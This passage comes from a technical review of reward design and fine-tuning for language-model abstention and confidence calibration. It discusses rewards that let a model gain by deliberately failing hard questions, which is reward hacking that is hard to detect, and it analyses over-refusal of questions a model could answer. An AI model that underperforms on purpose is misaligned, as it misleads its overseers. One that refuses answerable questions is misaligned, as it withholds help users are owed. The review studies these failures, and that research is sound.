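| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | No |
| Brier score only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | Yes |
| Correctness and k × Brier score | 1 − k(1 − c)² | −kc² | Only if k is above 1 |
| Correctness and log score | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | Yes |
| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | No |

The correctness-only reward passes because it gives the model no incentive to be wrong, though it doesn't encourage honesty about confidence either. RLCR is the third reward with k = 1. If k is 2, an honest answer earns q(2q − 1) on average, which is negative whenever q is below 0.5. A model could then earn more by deliberately failing every question it would probably get wrong. Its accuracy would fall only on hard questions, so the problem would be harder to notice than a total collapse.

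With the log score, a model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrong when its chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this reward on a guessing game with five options and an invalid answer. The model almost always chose the invalid answer with zero confidence, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% for RLCR. But the same reward did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, so a model does not always learn to fail when the reward favors it.

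Tan and colleagues tested rewards on two versions of HotpotQA and two math datasets, and found that selective hacking can occur with rewards that break the conditions, while rewards that meet them were resistant. Rewards that meet the conditions can still encourage different mistakes. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 0.98 points under RLCR but about 3.6 under the Brier-log hybrid, so the hybrid pushes models toward underconfidence. In the experiments, models tended to show the biases expected from their rewards.

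The theory also connects confidence rewards to refusal rewards. Suppose a model states confidence c, and a grader then draws a random threshold t with probability density 2(1 − t), so that lower thresholds are more likely. The answer counts only if c is above t. A counted answer earns 1 if correct and loses t/(1 − t) if wrong, while an uncounted answer earns 0. The average reward is then 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, exactly as in RLCR. Training with RLCR therefore amounts to training for every refusal threshold at once, while TruthRL uses only the threshold of 0.5.

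### Can a refusal reward make a model refuse everything?

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, argue that penalizing wrong answers can lead to a different collapse, in which a model refuses even questions it can answer. In their model of training, the collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
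- The model decides whether to answer different questions through a shared internal signal with a limited range.
- The model refuses by choosing a separate action, rather than by reporting low confidence.

Suppose the model answers a question with probability P = σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts and σ is the logistic function used earlier. If answering earns m points on average, a small change in v changes the expected reward by

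P(1 − P) × m.

The first factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that rarely answers has little chance to learn that answering would earn more reward.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving too far from the original, but this may not prevent the problem. Che and colleagues show that the force pulling v back toward its original value contains the same factor P(1 − P), so it weakens as P approaches 0 or 1, just when it is needed.

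The shared signal explains why the model also stops answering questions it could get right. If each question had its own v, training would lower v for hard questions and raise it for easy ones. Because the signal is shared, losses on hard questions make the model less likely to answer easy ones too.

The theory also predicts how fast the collapse happens. When P is small, v falls at a rate roughly proportional to P, and equal falls in v reduce P by equal proportions. P therefore declines at a rate proportional to P², so it shrinks roughly as 1 divided by training time. The average reward rises from a negative value toward zero at about the same rate, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement while the model stopped answering.

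Another problem is that GRPO can cancel the size of the penalty for wrong answers, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group contains one wrong answer and seven refusals, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 100. When answers are rare, every penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering moves to a 50% chance of being right. With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 82%, so training would encourage answers with a 60% chance of being right even though they lose points on average.

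Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question during training, report its confidence, and be rewarded for both correctness and accurate confidence. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when the model is in use. If the reward includes the Brier score, the incentive to change a reported confidence c is 2(q − c), where q is the chance that the answer is right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, this is 1.18 when c is 0.01, so the incentive stays strong even when the model starts with very low confidence. RLCR with a threshold added afterward fits this design.

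Within ten training steps, the penalty rule made a 1.5-billion-parameter language model refuse questions it could still solve. The model's coverage, accuracy and calibration all improved when it was trained to report its confidence instead. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed into refusal but later began answering again, which the theory allows.

TruthRL did not collapse in this way, and its results suggest some reasons. With documents, Llama 3.1 8B gave more correct answers than wrong ones on CRAG before training, so answering already earned points on average and the first condition did not hold. Without documents, both models initially lost points by answering, yet after training Llama answered 55% of the CRAG questions and Qwen 34%.

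The second condition may not have held in those cases. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their main result for full text generation does not cover ordinary language models, which use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and what to say. TruthRL's penalty is already 1, so GRPO's cancellation does not change its intended threshold. The failure with the rule-based grader is closer to what the theory predicts, since rejecting correct answers would make answering lose points on average. But Wei and colleagues did not test whether the theory's mechanism caused that failure.

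### Training for different confidence targets

TruthRL trains a model for one threshold, but users may accept more errors when brainstorming than when checking a drug dose. He and colleagues trained a single model to follow a target stated in the prompt, such as 0.9, which means at least 90% of the answers it gives should be right. Wu and colleagues' earlier attempt to train a model on many thresholds, which failed, used a penalty of t/(1 − t) for each target t.

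He and colleagues trace that failure partly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains two correct answers and six wrong ones. A wrong answer loses 0.11 points at a target of 0.1 and 9 points at a target of 0.9, but in both cases the correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

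Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. This restores the difference between targets, but the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few groups with high targets can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies every reward by (1 − t)^b and raises b steadily from 0 to 1. When b reaches 1, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 − t and a wrong one gets −t. Multiplying all the rewards for a target by the same positive number doesn't change whether answering or refusing has the higher expected reward, so the model should still answer only when its chance of being right is above t.

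He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 math and HotpotQA examples, with targets from 0 to 0.9, and tested it on eight benchmarks.

| Target in the prompt | Refusal rate | Answer precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 19% | about 68% |
| 0.9 | about 49% | about 81% |

The models trained with TruthRL, the correctness-only reward and the earlier method barely responded to the target. RLEC's refusals were also better than random. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 55 correct answers per 100 questions at the lower target and 41 at the higher one. If the additional refusals at the higher target had been random, about 35 correct answers would have remained.

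RLEC largely preserved the model's general abilities. With the 4-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues report calibration similar to RLCR's, and with a 30-billion-parameter model, a lower rate of overconfidence. But when prompted for 90% precision, the smaller model was right on only about 81% of the questions it answered.

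## How do unhelpful documents change confidence, refusal and accuracy?

Most of the experiments so far tested what models can recall by themselves. A retrieval-augmented model also has to handle documents that may not contain the answer. Zhou and colleagues studied how such documents affect models that were not specially trained to refuse.

Qwen2.5-7B answered the Chinese questions and a Llama 3.1 model answered the English ones, because each model did much worse in the other language. The results below are for RGB, a test set for retrieval-augmented models. The prompts contained either no document or a fixed mix of supporting and irrelevant ones. A search system picked the irrelevant documents for their similarity to the question, so many were probably on the right topic.

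### Brier scores with different documents

The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for three of the nine confidence measures they tried.

| Confidence measure | No document | 10 irrelevant | 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | 5 supporting, 5 irrelevant | 1 supporting, 19 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Agreement, Chinese | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.150 | 0.075 |
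| Stated confidence, English | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Stated confidence, Chinese | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 | 0.242 | 0.124 |
| Similarity, English | 0.200 | 0.229 | 0.292 | 0.275 | 0.262 |
| Similarity, Chinese | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.297 | 0.268 | 0.283 |

The agreement measure compares 16 responses to the same question. On this measure, compared with having no documents, ten irrelevant documents made Llama's score on the English questions worse, while one supporting document among nine irrelevant ones made it far better. Adding ten more irrelevant documents hardly changed that improvement. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the key factor is whether the prompt contains any supporting document.

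The Chinese results are less clear. Irrelevant documents changed Qwen's agreement score by only 0.011, and five supporting documents gave a worse score than one. Each language was tested with a different model, so the difference could come from the model or the questions.

Results based on stated confidence contradict the finding that irrelevant documents harm calibration. Zhou and colleagues asked models for their confidence with four different prompts, and with all four, in both languages, the Brier score was better with ten irrelevant documents than with none. Across all nine measures and both languages, irrelevant documents worsened the score in nine of 18 cases and improved it in the other nine. The results for stated confidence are also erratic. With the prompt in the table, Llama scored 0.208 with nine irrelevant documents beside the supporting one, but 0.042 with 19. The evidence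 that irrelevant documents harm calibration therefore comes from the measures based on repeated sampling, and mainly from the English questions.

The similarity measure gives higher confidence when the 16 responses are more alike. Its score got worse when a supporting document was present, probably because its confidence was too low. For example, a model that answered every question correctly but always had 46% confidence would score 0.292.

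The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it improves with a supporting document partly because the model is right more often. For Qwen, we can use the published answer precision to compare each agreement score with the score for giving every answer the same confidence, equal to that precision.

| Documents | Answer precision | Brier score with constant confidence | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
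| None | 41% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 10 irrelevant | 17% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | 86% | 0.12 | 0.08 |

This comparison assumes that both sets of figures come from the same Chinese questions, and that a single answer is right about as often as the most frequent of 16 answers. If so, calibration became much worse even though the score changed only from 0.25 to 0.26. With irrelevant documents, Qwen scored as badly as a model that gave every answer 52% confidence when only 17% were right. With a supporting document, it scored better than it would have by giving every answer the same confidence, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

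The same figures also weaken the paper's conclusion that models generally "know they don't know" when they have no documents. Without documents, Qwen's agreement score was no better than it would have been if Qwen had reported the same confidence for every question.

### More refusals, and more errors on known questions

Zhou and colleagues publish rates rather than counts for Qwen's answers and refusals, but the rates are consistent with a test of 300 questions. By their rule, Qwen should answer the 152 questions it usually gets right without documents and refuse the other 148. The letters refer to the six outcomes in the first section.

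| Documents | A: correct | B: over-refusal | C: wrong | D: correct | E: proper refusal | F: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119 | 0 | 33 | 1 | 8 | 139 |
| 10 irrelevant | 22 | 54 | 76 | 10 | 55 | 83 |
| 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | 150 | 0 | 2 | 109 | 0 | 39 |

Without documents, Qwen almost never refused. With ten irrelevant documents, it refused 54 of the 152 questions it should answer, which is the over-refusal that Zhou and colleagues emphasize. Wrong answers among the 152 also rose, from 33 to 76, so over-refusal accounts for only just over half of the 97 correct answers that Qwen lost. A single supporting document removed both problems.

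Qwen refused questions at almost the same rate whether it should have answered them (36%) or refused them (37%). Irrelevant documents produced 47 more proper refusals, but wrong answers fell only from 172 to 159, while correct answers fell from 120 to 32. Under the scoring rule used earlier, this change would raise Qwen's score only if each wrong answer lost about seven points or more, and with that penalty Qwen would score higher by refusing every question.

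The 54 over-refusals are mistakes under Zhou and colleagues' rule, but not necessarily under Feng and colleagues' rule, which depends on the answer the model would have given. After reading the irrelevant documents, Qwen correctly answered only 22 of the 98 known questions it attempted. At that rate, it would have answered about 12 of the 54 refused questions correctly, so most of these refusals were proper under Feng and colleagues' rule. Under either rule, the documents caused the loss of correct answers, and the system could have recovered most of them by ignoring the documents.

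Irrelevant documents lowered accuracy on questions in the highly known and maybe known categories described earlier but raised it in the weakly known and unknown categories, perhaps because some of the documents contained useful hints. The refusal rate rose in all four categories.

### How over-refusal and overconfidence can occur together

Zhou and colleagues found both excessive refusal, which seems to indicate underconfidence, and overconfidence under the same conditions. The two findings are about different questions. Qwen refused 109 of the 300 questions and answered 191, and the Brier score is calculated only from those 191 answers.

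The two errors could also come from different kinds of documents. Suppose the question is when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended. If the documents describe the ski jump without giving dates, the model may refuse, although it could have recalled the date without them. If one document gives the date of another event, the model may repeat that date in 14 of the 16 responses, so the wrong answer gets a confidence of 0.88. This explanation is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it.

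Selective refusal could also cause part of the overconfidence. If a model refuses mainly when its responses would have disagreed, the remaining answers will agree more, whether or not they are right. A second pass with refusal disallowed, as in the Refusal Index, would show the size of this effect.

### Adding noise to a supporting passage

The experiment above always paired the supporting document with irrelevant ones, so its results do not show the effect of adding the irrelevant documents. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, started with a supporting passage alone and then added two unhelpful passages of the same kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three kinds of unhelpful passages. Irrelevant passages had nothing to do with the question, related ones were on the same topic but did not answer it, and misleading ones supported a wrong answer.

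They tested Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model of the same size, using stated confidence. The values below are averages over four question sets and three positions for the supporting passage (first, second or third).

| Passages | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | DeepSeek AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| With 2 irrelevant | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
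| With 2 related | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| With 2 misleading | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

Misleading passages did by far the most damage. Their effect was similar on the two question sets that Liu and colleagues analyze most closely, Natural Questions (real search queries) and Bamboogle (questions that require combining facts). They raised ECE on these sets by 31.6 percentage points for Llama and 35.1 for DeepSeek, and lowered AUROC by 9.1 and 16.1 points. Average confidence stayed about the same, so the models chose an answer and stated nearly as much confidence as they would have without any conflict. If a model states 90% confidence and is overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.49 means that it is right only about 41% of the time.

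A model given one true passage and two false ones may have no way to tell which is true, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The calibration error arises because the model doesn't lower its confidence to match. Confidence was worst at ranking right answers above wrong ones on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Llama's AUROC there fell as low as 0.29, which means its wrong answers usually had higher confidence than its right ones. Because these questions have only two possible answers, both false passages must support the same wrong one, which may explain why Llama was so confident in it.

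Irrelevant and related passages had smaller effects. On the same two question sets, irrelevant passages lowered AUROC by 8.6 points for Llama and 15.7 for DeepSeek, and related ones lowered it by 4.6 and 10.7. Average confidence rose in both cases, although the new passages added no evidence. Across all four sets, however, DeepSeek's ECE rose only from 0.108 to 0.121 with irrelevant passages. Its AUROC fell sharply on Bamboogle but barely fell on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Bamboogle is small, so its AUROC depends on few wrong answers.

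These results are consistent with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found better calibration with a mixed set of documents than with none. A supporting passage improves calibration a great deal, and noisy documents reduce that improvement.

Liu and colleagues also gave Llama three sets of passages without a supporting one.

| Passages, none supporting | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.273 | 0.738 |
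| Related | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| Misleading | 0.777 | 0.416 |

With irrelevant passages alone, Llama's ECE was almost three times as high as with the supporting passage alone, but its AUROC was also higher. Its confidence was too high overall but still separated right answers from wrong ones. A developer can correct this kind of overconfidence by rescaling the confidence scores.

The way Liu and colleagues score refusals may contribute to the high AUROC. They count a response as correct if it contains the right answer and as wrong otherwise. If a model replies that the passages don't contain the answer and gives 0% confidence, the reply counts as a wrong answer with the ideal confidence for a wrong answer, which improves both scores. Zhou and colleagues would exclude the reply. Liu and colleagues also didn't test models without passages, so their experiment can't show whether irrelevant passages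 are worse than none.

The researchers created the noisy passages for the experiment, but calibration was also poor with passages from a real search. When given the top three results from Wikipedia, four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had average expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.41 and 0.58.

### The Refusal Index when documents lack the answer

Unlike these two studies, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between refusing a question and getting it wrong when documents are present. They calculated this correlation, which they call the Refusal Index, for five models in four settings. Three of the settings use documents from a test called FaithEval.

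| Setting | What the model receives | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA | A question about a fact from Wikipedia, without a document | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | A misleading document | 0.56 |
| Inconsistency | Documents that contradict each other | 0.24 |
| Unanswerable | A document without the answer | 0.32 |

Pan and colleagues describe the correct answer as available in the first two settings and unavailable in the last two. In PreciseWikiQA, "available" means only that the models probably saw Wikipedia during training. Pan and colleagues conclude that models refuse less reliably when the context lacks the answer.

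The lower values come from mixed data, so they are hard to compare with the others. Questions in the last two settings have no right answer, so every answer a model gives is wrong. The index is a correlation, so it is undefined unless some answers are right and others are wrong. Pan and colleagues therefore mixed the questions from each setting with an equal number from PreciseWikiQA.

Adding unanswerable questions to a test can lower or raise the index even if the model treats the original questions exactly as before. In the earlier example, the model refused 40 of 100 questions, 30 of which it would have got wrong, and had an index of 0.63. Suppose 100 unanswerable questions are added. If the model refuses 40 of these as well, it has not distinguished them from the original ones, and the index for all 200 questions falls to about 0.42. If it refuses 80 of them, the index rises to about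 0.72.

A fall from 0.48 to 0.32 is a drop of one third, as is the fall from 0.63 to 0.42. The published averages are therefore about what we would expect if models refused unanswerable questions no more often than ordinary questions about Wikipedia. For contradictory documents, the averages are somewhat lower than that. The exact effect depends on each model's refusal and error rates, but the averages do not show that documents made models worse at choosing which ordinary questions to refuse.

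The index also varied widely between models. With unanswerable questions included, it was 0.12 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.52 for Mistral Large. Mistral Large's index was slightly higher than its 0.50 on PreciseWikiQA alone, so some models do detect that a document lacks the answer.

### Does retrieval make models refuse less?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the finding that documents cause over-refusal. It reports that models refused less often with retrieved documents than without any. The paper calls this paradoxical, because retrieval should help a model refuse when the evidence is missing.

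The first three rows of the table show their figures for large models, and the next two are for a smaller model, Mistral 7B. The last two rows are for Qwen2.5-7B in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

| Model and test | Refused without documents | Refused with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Mistral 7B, Musique | 29.8% | 11.8% |
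| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10 irrelevant documents | 2.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 supporting and 9 irrelevant | 2.7% | 0% |

The size of the drop for the large models is uncertain. The paper does not specify which questions these figures come from, though a caption links Gemini's 100% to FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. Given Claude's published accuracy with documents, it could have refused at most 36% of questions in FreshQA, 45% in Musique and 49% in HotpotQA, all below the reported 52%.

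Much of the conflict arises because the studies used different kinds of documents. Joren and colleagues call a set of documents sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer. Unlike a supporting document, a sufficient set may give a wrong answer. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the documents, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. It labeled the documents sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA and about 45% of those in Musique and HotpotQA, two sets that require combining facts. Their average refusal rate therefore covers both useful and unhelpful documents, while Zhou and colleagues tested only irrelevant ones.

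On the 115 cases with human labels, Joren and colleagues separated the two kinds.

| Model | Refused, sufficient | Wrong, sufficient | Refused, insufficient | Wrong, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 17.5% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
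| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 25.4% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All five models refused far more often when the documents were insufficient, as Qwen did with irrelevant ones, but they also gave many wrong answers. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered from insufficient documents, it was right only about one time in five.

The refusal rate without documents also limits how much documents can change it. Gemini refused every FreshQA question without documents, so adding them could only lower its rate. Joren and colleagues suggest that it refused because the answers change over time. Qwen refused fewer than 3% of its questions without documents, so its rate could hardly fall.

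Differences in the prompts may also have contributed to the drop. With documents, the large models had to use only the search results and end with a line that began "The answer is:". The instructions did not mention refusing. The paper does not give the prompt for these models without documents, so we cannot check how the wording differed.

Mistral 7B provides a better comparison, because both of its prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Documents lowered its refusal rate on Musique but raised it slightly on HotpotQA, although about the same share of the documents was sufficient in each. The prompts and the quality of the documents can't easily explain this difference, but the starting rates might. Without documents, Mistral refused almost four times as often on Musique as on HotpotQA.

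When Mistral refused less often on Musique, its correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8% and its wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. A lower refusal rate is desirable when documents supply missing facts.

Joren and colleagues suggest that any document may raise a model's confidence and so make it less willing to refuse, but they did not compare confidence with and without documents. Liu and colleagues found that stated confidence rose with irrelevant passages, which fits this idea. However, Qwen refused more often with irrelevant documents, even though it was overconfident in the answers it gave. Joren and colleagues also do not report separately how often the large models refused, without documents, the questions whose documents later turned out to be insufficient, so the comparison that would settle the matter for these models is missing.

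Refusing whenever the documents are insufficient would not be a good rule either, because the leading models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of such questions on the three question sets, according to the paper's summary. Sometimes the models could answer without the documents or guessed right between two options, and sometimes a document supplied one missing fact and the rest came from the model's training.

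Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from both the language model's own confidence and a label for whether the documents were sufficient, then refused the questions with the highest predicted risk. On HotpotQA, this gave higher answer precision than using confidence alone. The gain was more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions, and more than 10 points for Gemma 2 27B when it answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk. The label evidently added information about the quality of the documents that the confidence scores did not contain. It gave no improvement for Gemma on Musique, where the model answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly.

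## What does fine-tuning a model to refuse do to its calibration and accuracy?

Joren and colleagues left the language model unchanged and used a separate statistical model to decide when to refuse. Developers can also fine-tune the language model itself on examples of refusals. The model learns to reproduce responses that researchers have prepared, so the researchers have to decide in advance which questions it should refuse.

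### How R-tuning works

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced a widely used method with four steps:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. The researchers compare its answers with the correct ones and sort the questions into "certain" (answered correctly) and "uncertain" (answered wrongly).
3. They write a target response for each question, depending on its group.
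4. They fine-tune the original model on all the questions and targets.

They tried two kinds of target. Suppose the model says that Hippolyte Le Bas died in Lyon, when the correct answer is Paris. In their main version, the target is still "Paris", followed by a question about whether the model is sure and the reply "I am unsure". If the model had answered correctly, the reply would be "I am sure". In the other version, the target is a refusal, such as "It is impossible to know", and the model never sees the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues use the refusal version, and from here on "R-tuning" means that version.

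The next table shows results for LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model trained on half the topics in each set. The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning, which used the correct answer as the target for every question.

| Test questions | Correct, untrained | Correct, ordinary fine-tuning | Correct, R-tuning | Answer precision, R-tuning | Known questions refused |
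|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same topics | 41.5% | 66.5% | 38.3% | 87.1% | 17% |
| ParaRel, new topics | 34.5% | 41.8% | 23.0% | 76.1% | 40% |
| MMLU, same topics | 41.4% | 43.0% | 24.4% | 57.5% | 43% |
| MMLU, new topics | 47.6% | 51.2% | 32.5% | 67.3% | 37% |

The last column measures over-refusal, which is the share of the questions the untrained model got right that the R-tuned model refused. It is calculated from the published accuracies.

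R-tuning taught the model to refuse selectively. On familiar ParaRel topics, the R-tuned model answered 44% of the questions and gave 38 correct answers per 100 questions asked. The ordinary fine-tuned model would have given about 29 if it had answered a random 44%. But in all four rows, the R-tuned model gave fewer correct answers than the model had given before fine-tuning. On new topics and on MMLU, it refused roughly two in five of the questions the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

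The R-tuned models also refused at least 97% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, while the untrained models refused at most 28%. Because these sets contain no answerable questions, a model that refused everything would score 100%.

R-tuning may partly teach a model which questions are hard for language models in general. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the training questions, which another model had sorted into certain and uncertain. GPT-3.5's answers usually varied more on the uncertain ones.

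### The original claim about calibration

Zhang and colleagues also claim that learning uncertainty improves calibration, but their evidence comes from versions in which the model always gives an answer.

The main version of the method had a higher average precision (AP) than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. To calculate AP, the researchers ranked a model's answers by confidence. For each correct answer, they found the share of correct answers among those ranked at least as high, and then they averaged these shares. Like AUROC, AP depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it does not measure calibration. It also tends to rise with accuracy, because even a random ranking has an AP about equal to the model's accuracy.

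The ECE results are more relevant, but they come from a variant called R-Tuning-U, which sorts questions without checking the answers. The model answers each question ten times. R-Tuning-U then labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure" and the other half "sure". The training target always includes the correct answer. R-Tuning-U had a lower ECE (0.018 to 0.212) than ordinary fine-tuning (0.200 to 0.291) in all 12 comparisons. Accuracy also rose in most cases, for example from 65.8% to 70.5% for LLaMA-13B on familiar ParaRel topics.

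Some of this improvement may come from how they measured confidence. For the ordinary model, they used the share of ten answers that agreed. For models trained with their method, they describe combining the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure". R-Tuning-U also labels half of the training questions "unsure" whatever the model's accuracy, which may keep its confidence near the middle of the scale. This would lower ECE when accuracy is also near the middle, but not when it is very low. OpenLLaMA-3B answered 23% of questions on familiar MMLU topics correctly with an average confidence of 44%, and this 21-point gap accounts for nearly all of its ECE of 0.212.

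### Why R-tuning causes over-refusal

On familiar ParaRel topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy from 41.5% to 66.5%. R-tuning sorts questions by the answers the model gives before training, so it must have labeled as "uncertain" many questions that the model could soon have learned to answer. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) call this "dynamic conflict" in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* and consider it one of two main causes of over-refusal.

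The other cause, "static conflict", arises when similar questions have opposite targets. A model might correctly give the birthplace of one politician but not of another, even though its internal representations of the two questions are nearly identical. If the target is an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other, the model may learn to refuse both. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues searched for a very similar question with an answer as its target for each question with a refusal as its target. They found many such pairs in R-tuning data.

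To test for dynamic conflict, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and consistently. Although this training added no new facts, the probability of the correct option rose on 69% of the 5,175 MMLU questions where it had started below 0.5.

This figure probably overstates the problem. Any rise in probability counts, even if the model still gets the question wrong, and random changes would produce rises on about half the questions. Assuming Zhu and colleagues tested all of the roughly 14,000 questions, the probability rose on only about 13% of those that started at 0.5 or above. Training may therefore have made the probabilities less extreme without making many more answers correct. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, only 12% of the questions with low initial accuracy improved. That figure is not directly comparable, because accuracy was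 measured from ten sampled answers, and a question with no correct answers before or after training does not count as improved.

The proposed remedy, CRaFT, changes which questions go into the training data. It drops questions the model initially got wrong if a short round of fine-tuning made a correct answer more likely. It then keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown questions with the least consistent ones. One drawback is that the model sees few examples of refusing questions to which it consistently gives the same wrong answer, and it would give those answers with high confidence.

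The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, as percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, in that order.

| Training | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.5 / 30.5 / 0.0 | 55.0 / 38.1 / 6.9 |
| R-tuning | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a way to reduce over-refusal, but it made the model refuse more often than R-tuning did and give fewer correct answers. The same happened in seven of their eight comparisons. They consider it an improvement because of their main score, which works out to

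correct − wrong × (initial correct / initial wrong).

This is the scoring rule used earlier, with λ set to the untrained model's ratio of correct to wrong answers. Here λ is about 2, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above about 67%. By this rule, CRaFT scores 34.0 on MMLU and R-tuning scores 20.4. On TriviaQA, CRaFT scores 21.5 and R-tuning 18.8. With λ = 1, the untrained model would have the highest score on TriviaQA, at 33.6, followed by CRaFT at 32.6 and R-tuning at 32.2.

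CRaFT's refusals were more selective than the R-tuned model's, especially on MMLU. If the R-tuned model had refused more MMLU questions at random until it answered as few as CRaFT did, it would have given 47 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with CRaFT's 53. On TriviaQA the difference was about one correct answer per 100 questions.

The results also suggest two causes of lost accuracy besides the conflicts. Ordinary fine-tuning alone reduced correct answers on TriviaQA from 66.8% to 55.0%, about half of the total drop under R-tuning. Both R-tuning and CRaFT also used four refusals for every answer in the training data, which would make a model more likely to refuse regardless of the quality of the labels. Zhu and colleagues did not report how either method affected calibration.

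### Fine-tuning with documents in the prompt

R-tuning uses questions alone, so it doesn't train the model to handle documents. Zhou and colleagues compared it with in-context fine-tuning (ICFT), which adds documents to the training prompts. Earlier work had mostly used supporting documents and correct answers, but Zhou and colleagues created four variants by adding irrelevant documents and, in some cases, refusals.

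| Variant | Documents in the prompt | Target for known questions | Target for unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICFT(n) | Irrelevant only | Correct answer | Refusal |
| ICFT(p) | Supporting only | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| ICFT(pn) | Supporting and irrelevant | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| ICFT(w) | All the ICFT(n) and ICFT(pn) examples | Correct answer | Refusal if all the documents are irrelevant, otherwise the correct answer |

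In the variant names, n and p stand for negative and positive documents. ICFT(n) trains the model to ignore the documents and answer from memory, or to refuse if it does not know the answer. ICFT(p) and ICFT(pn) contain no refusals. Both train the model to find the answer in a document, and ICFT(pn) also requires it to pick out the right document. All the variants use the same training questions.

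Zhou and colleagues tested the trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B under three conditions. The table leaves out ICFT(p), which never refused and usually performed much like ICFT(pn), and ICFT(w), which refused at most 6% of the questions.

| Documents | Model | Overall accuracy | Refusal F1 | Over-refusal rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | 0.427 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.245 |
| None | R-tuning | 0.457 | 0.335 | 0.105 | 0.191 |
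| None | ICFT(n) | 0.487 | 0.245 | 0.039 | 0.226 |
| None | ICFT(pn) | 0.440 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 10 irrelevant | Untrained | 0.290 | 0.341 | 0.355 | 0.325 |
| 10 irrelevant | R-tuning | 0.457 | 0.579 | 0.678 | 0.408 |
| 10 irrelevant | ICFT(n) | 0.620 | 0.601 | 0.270 | 0.216 |
| 10 irrelevant | ICFT(pn) | 0.430 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 |
| 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | Untrained | 0.863 | 0 | 0 | 0.079 |
| 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | R-tuning | 0.830 | 0.301 | 0.066 | 0.127 |
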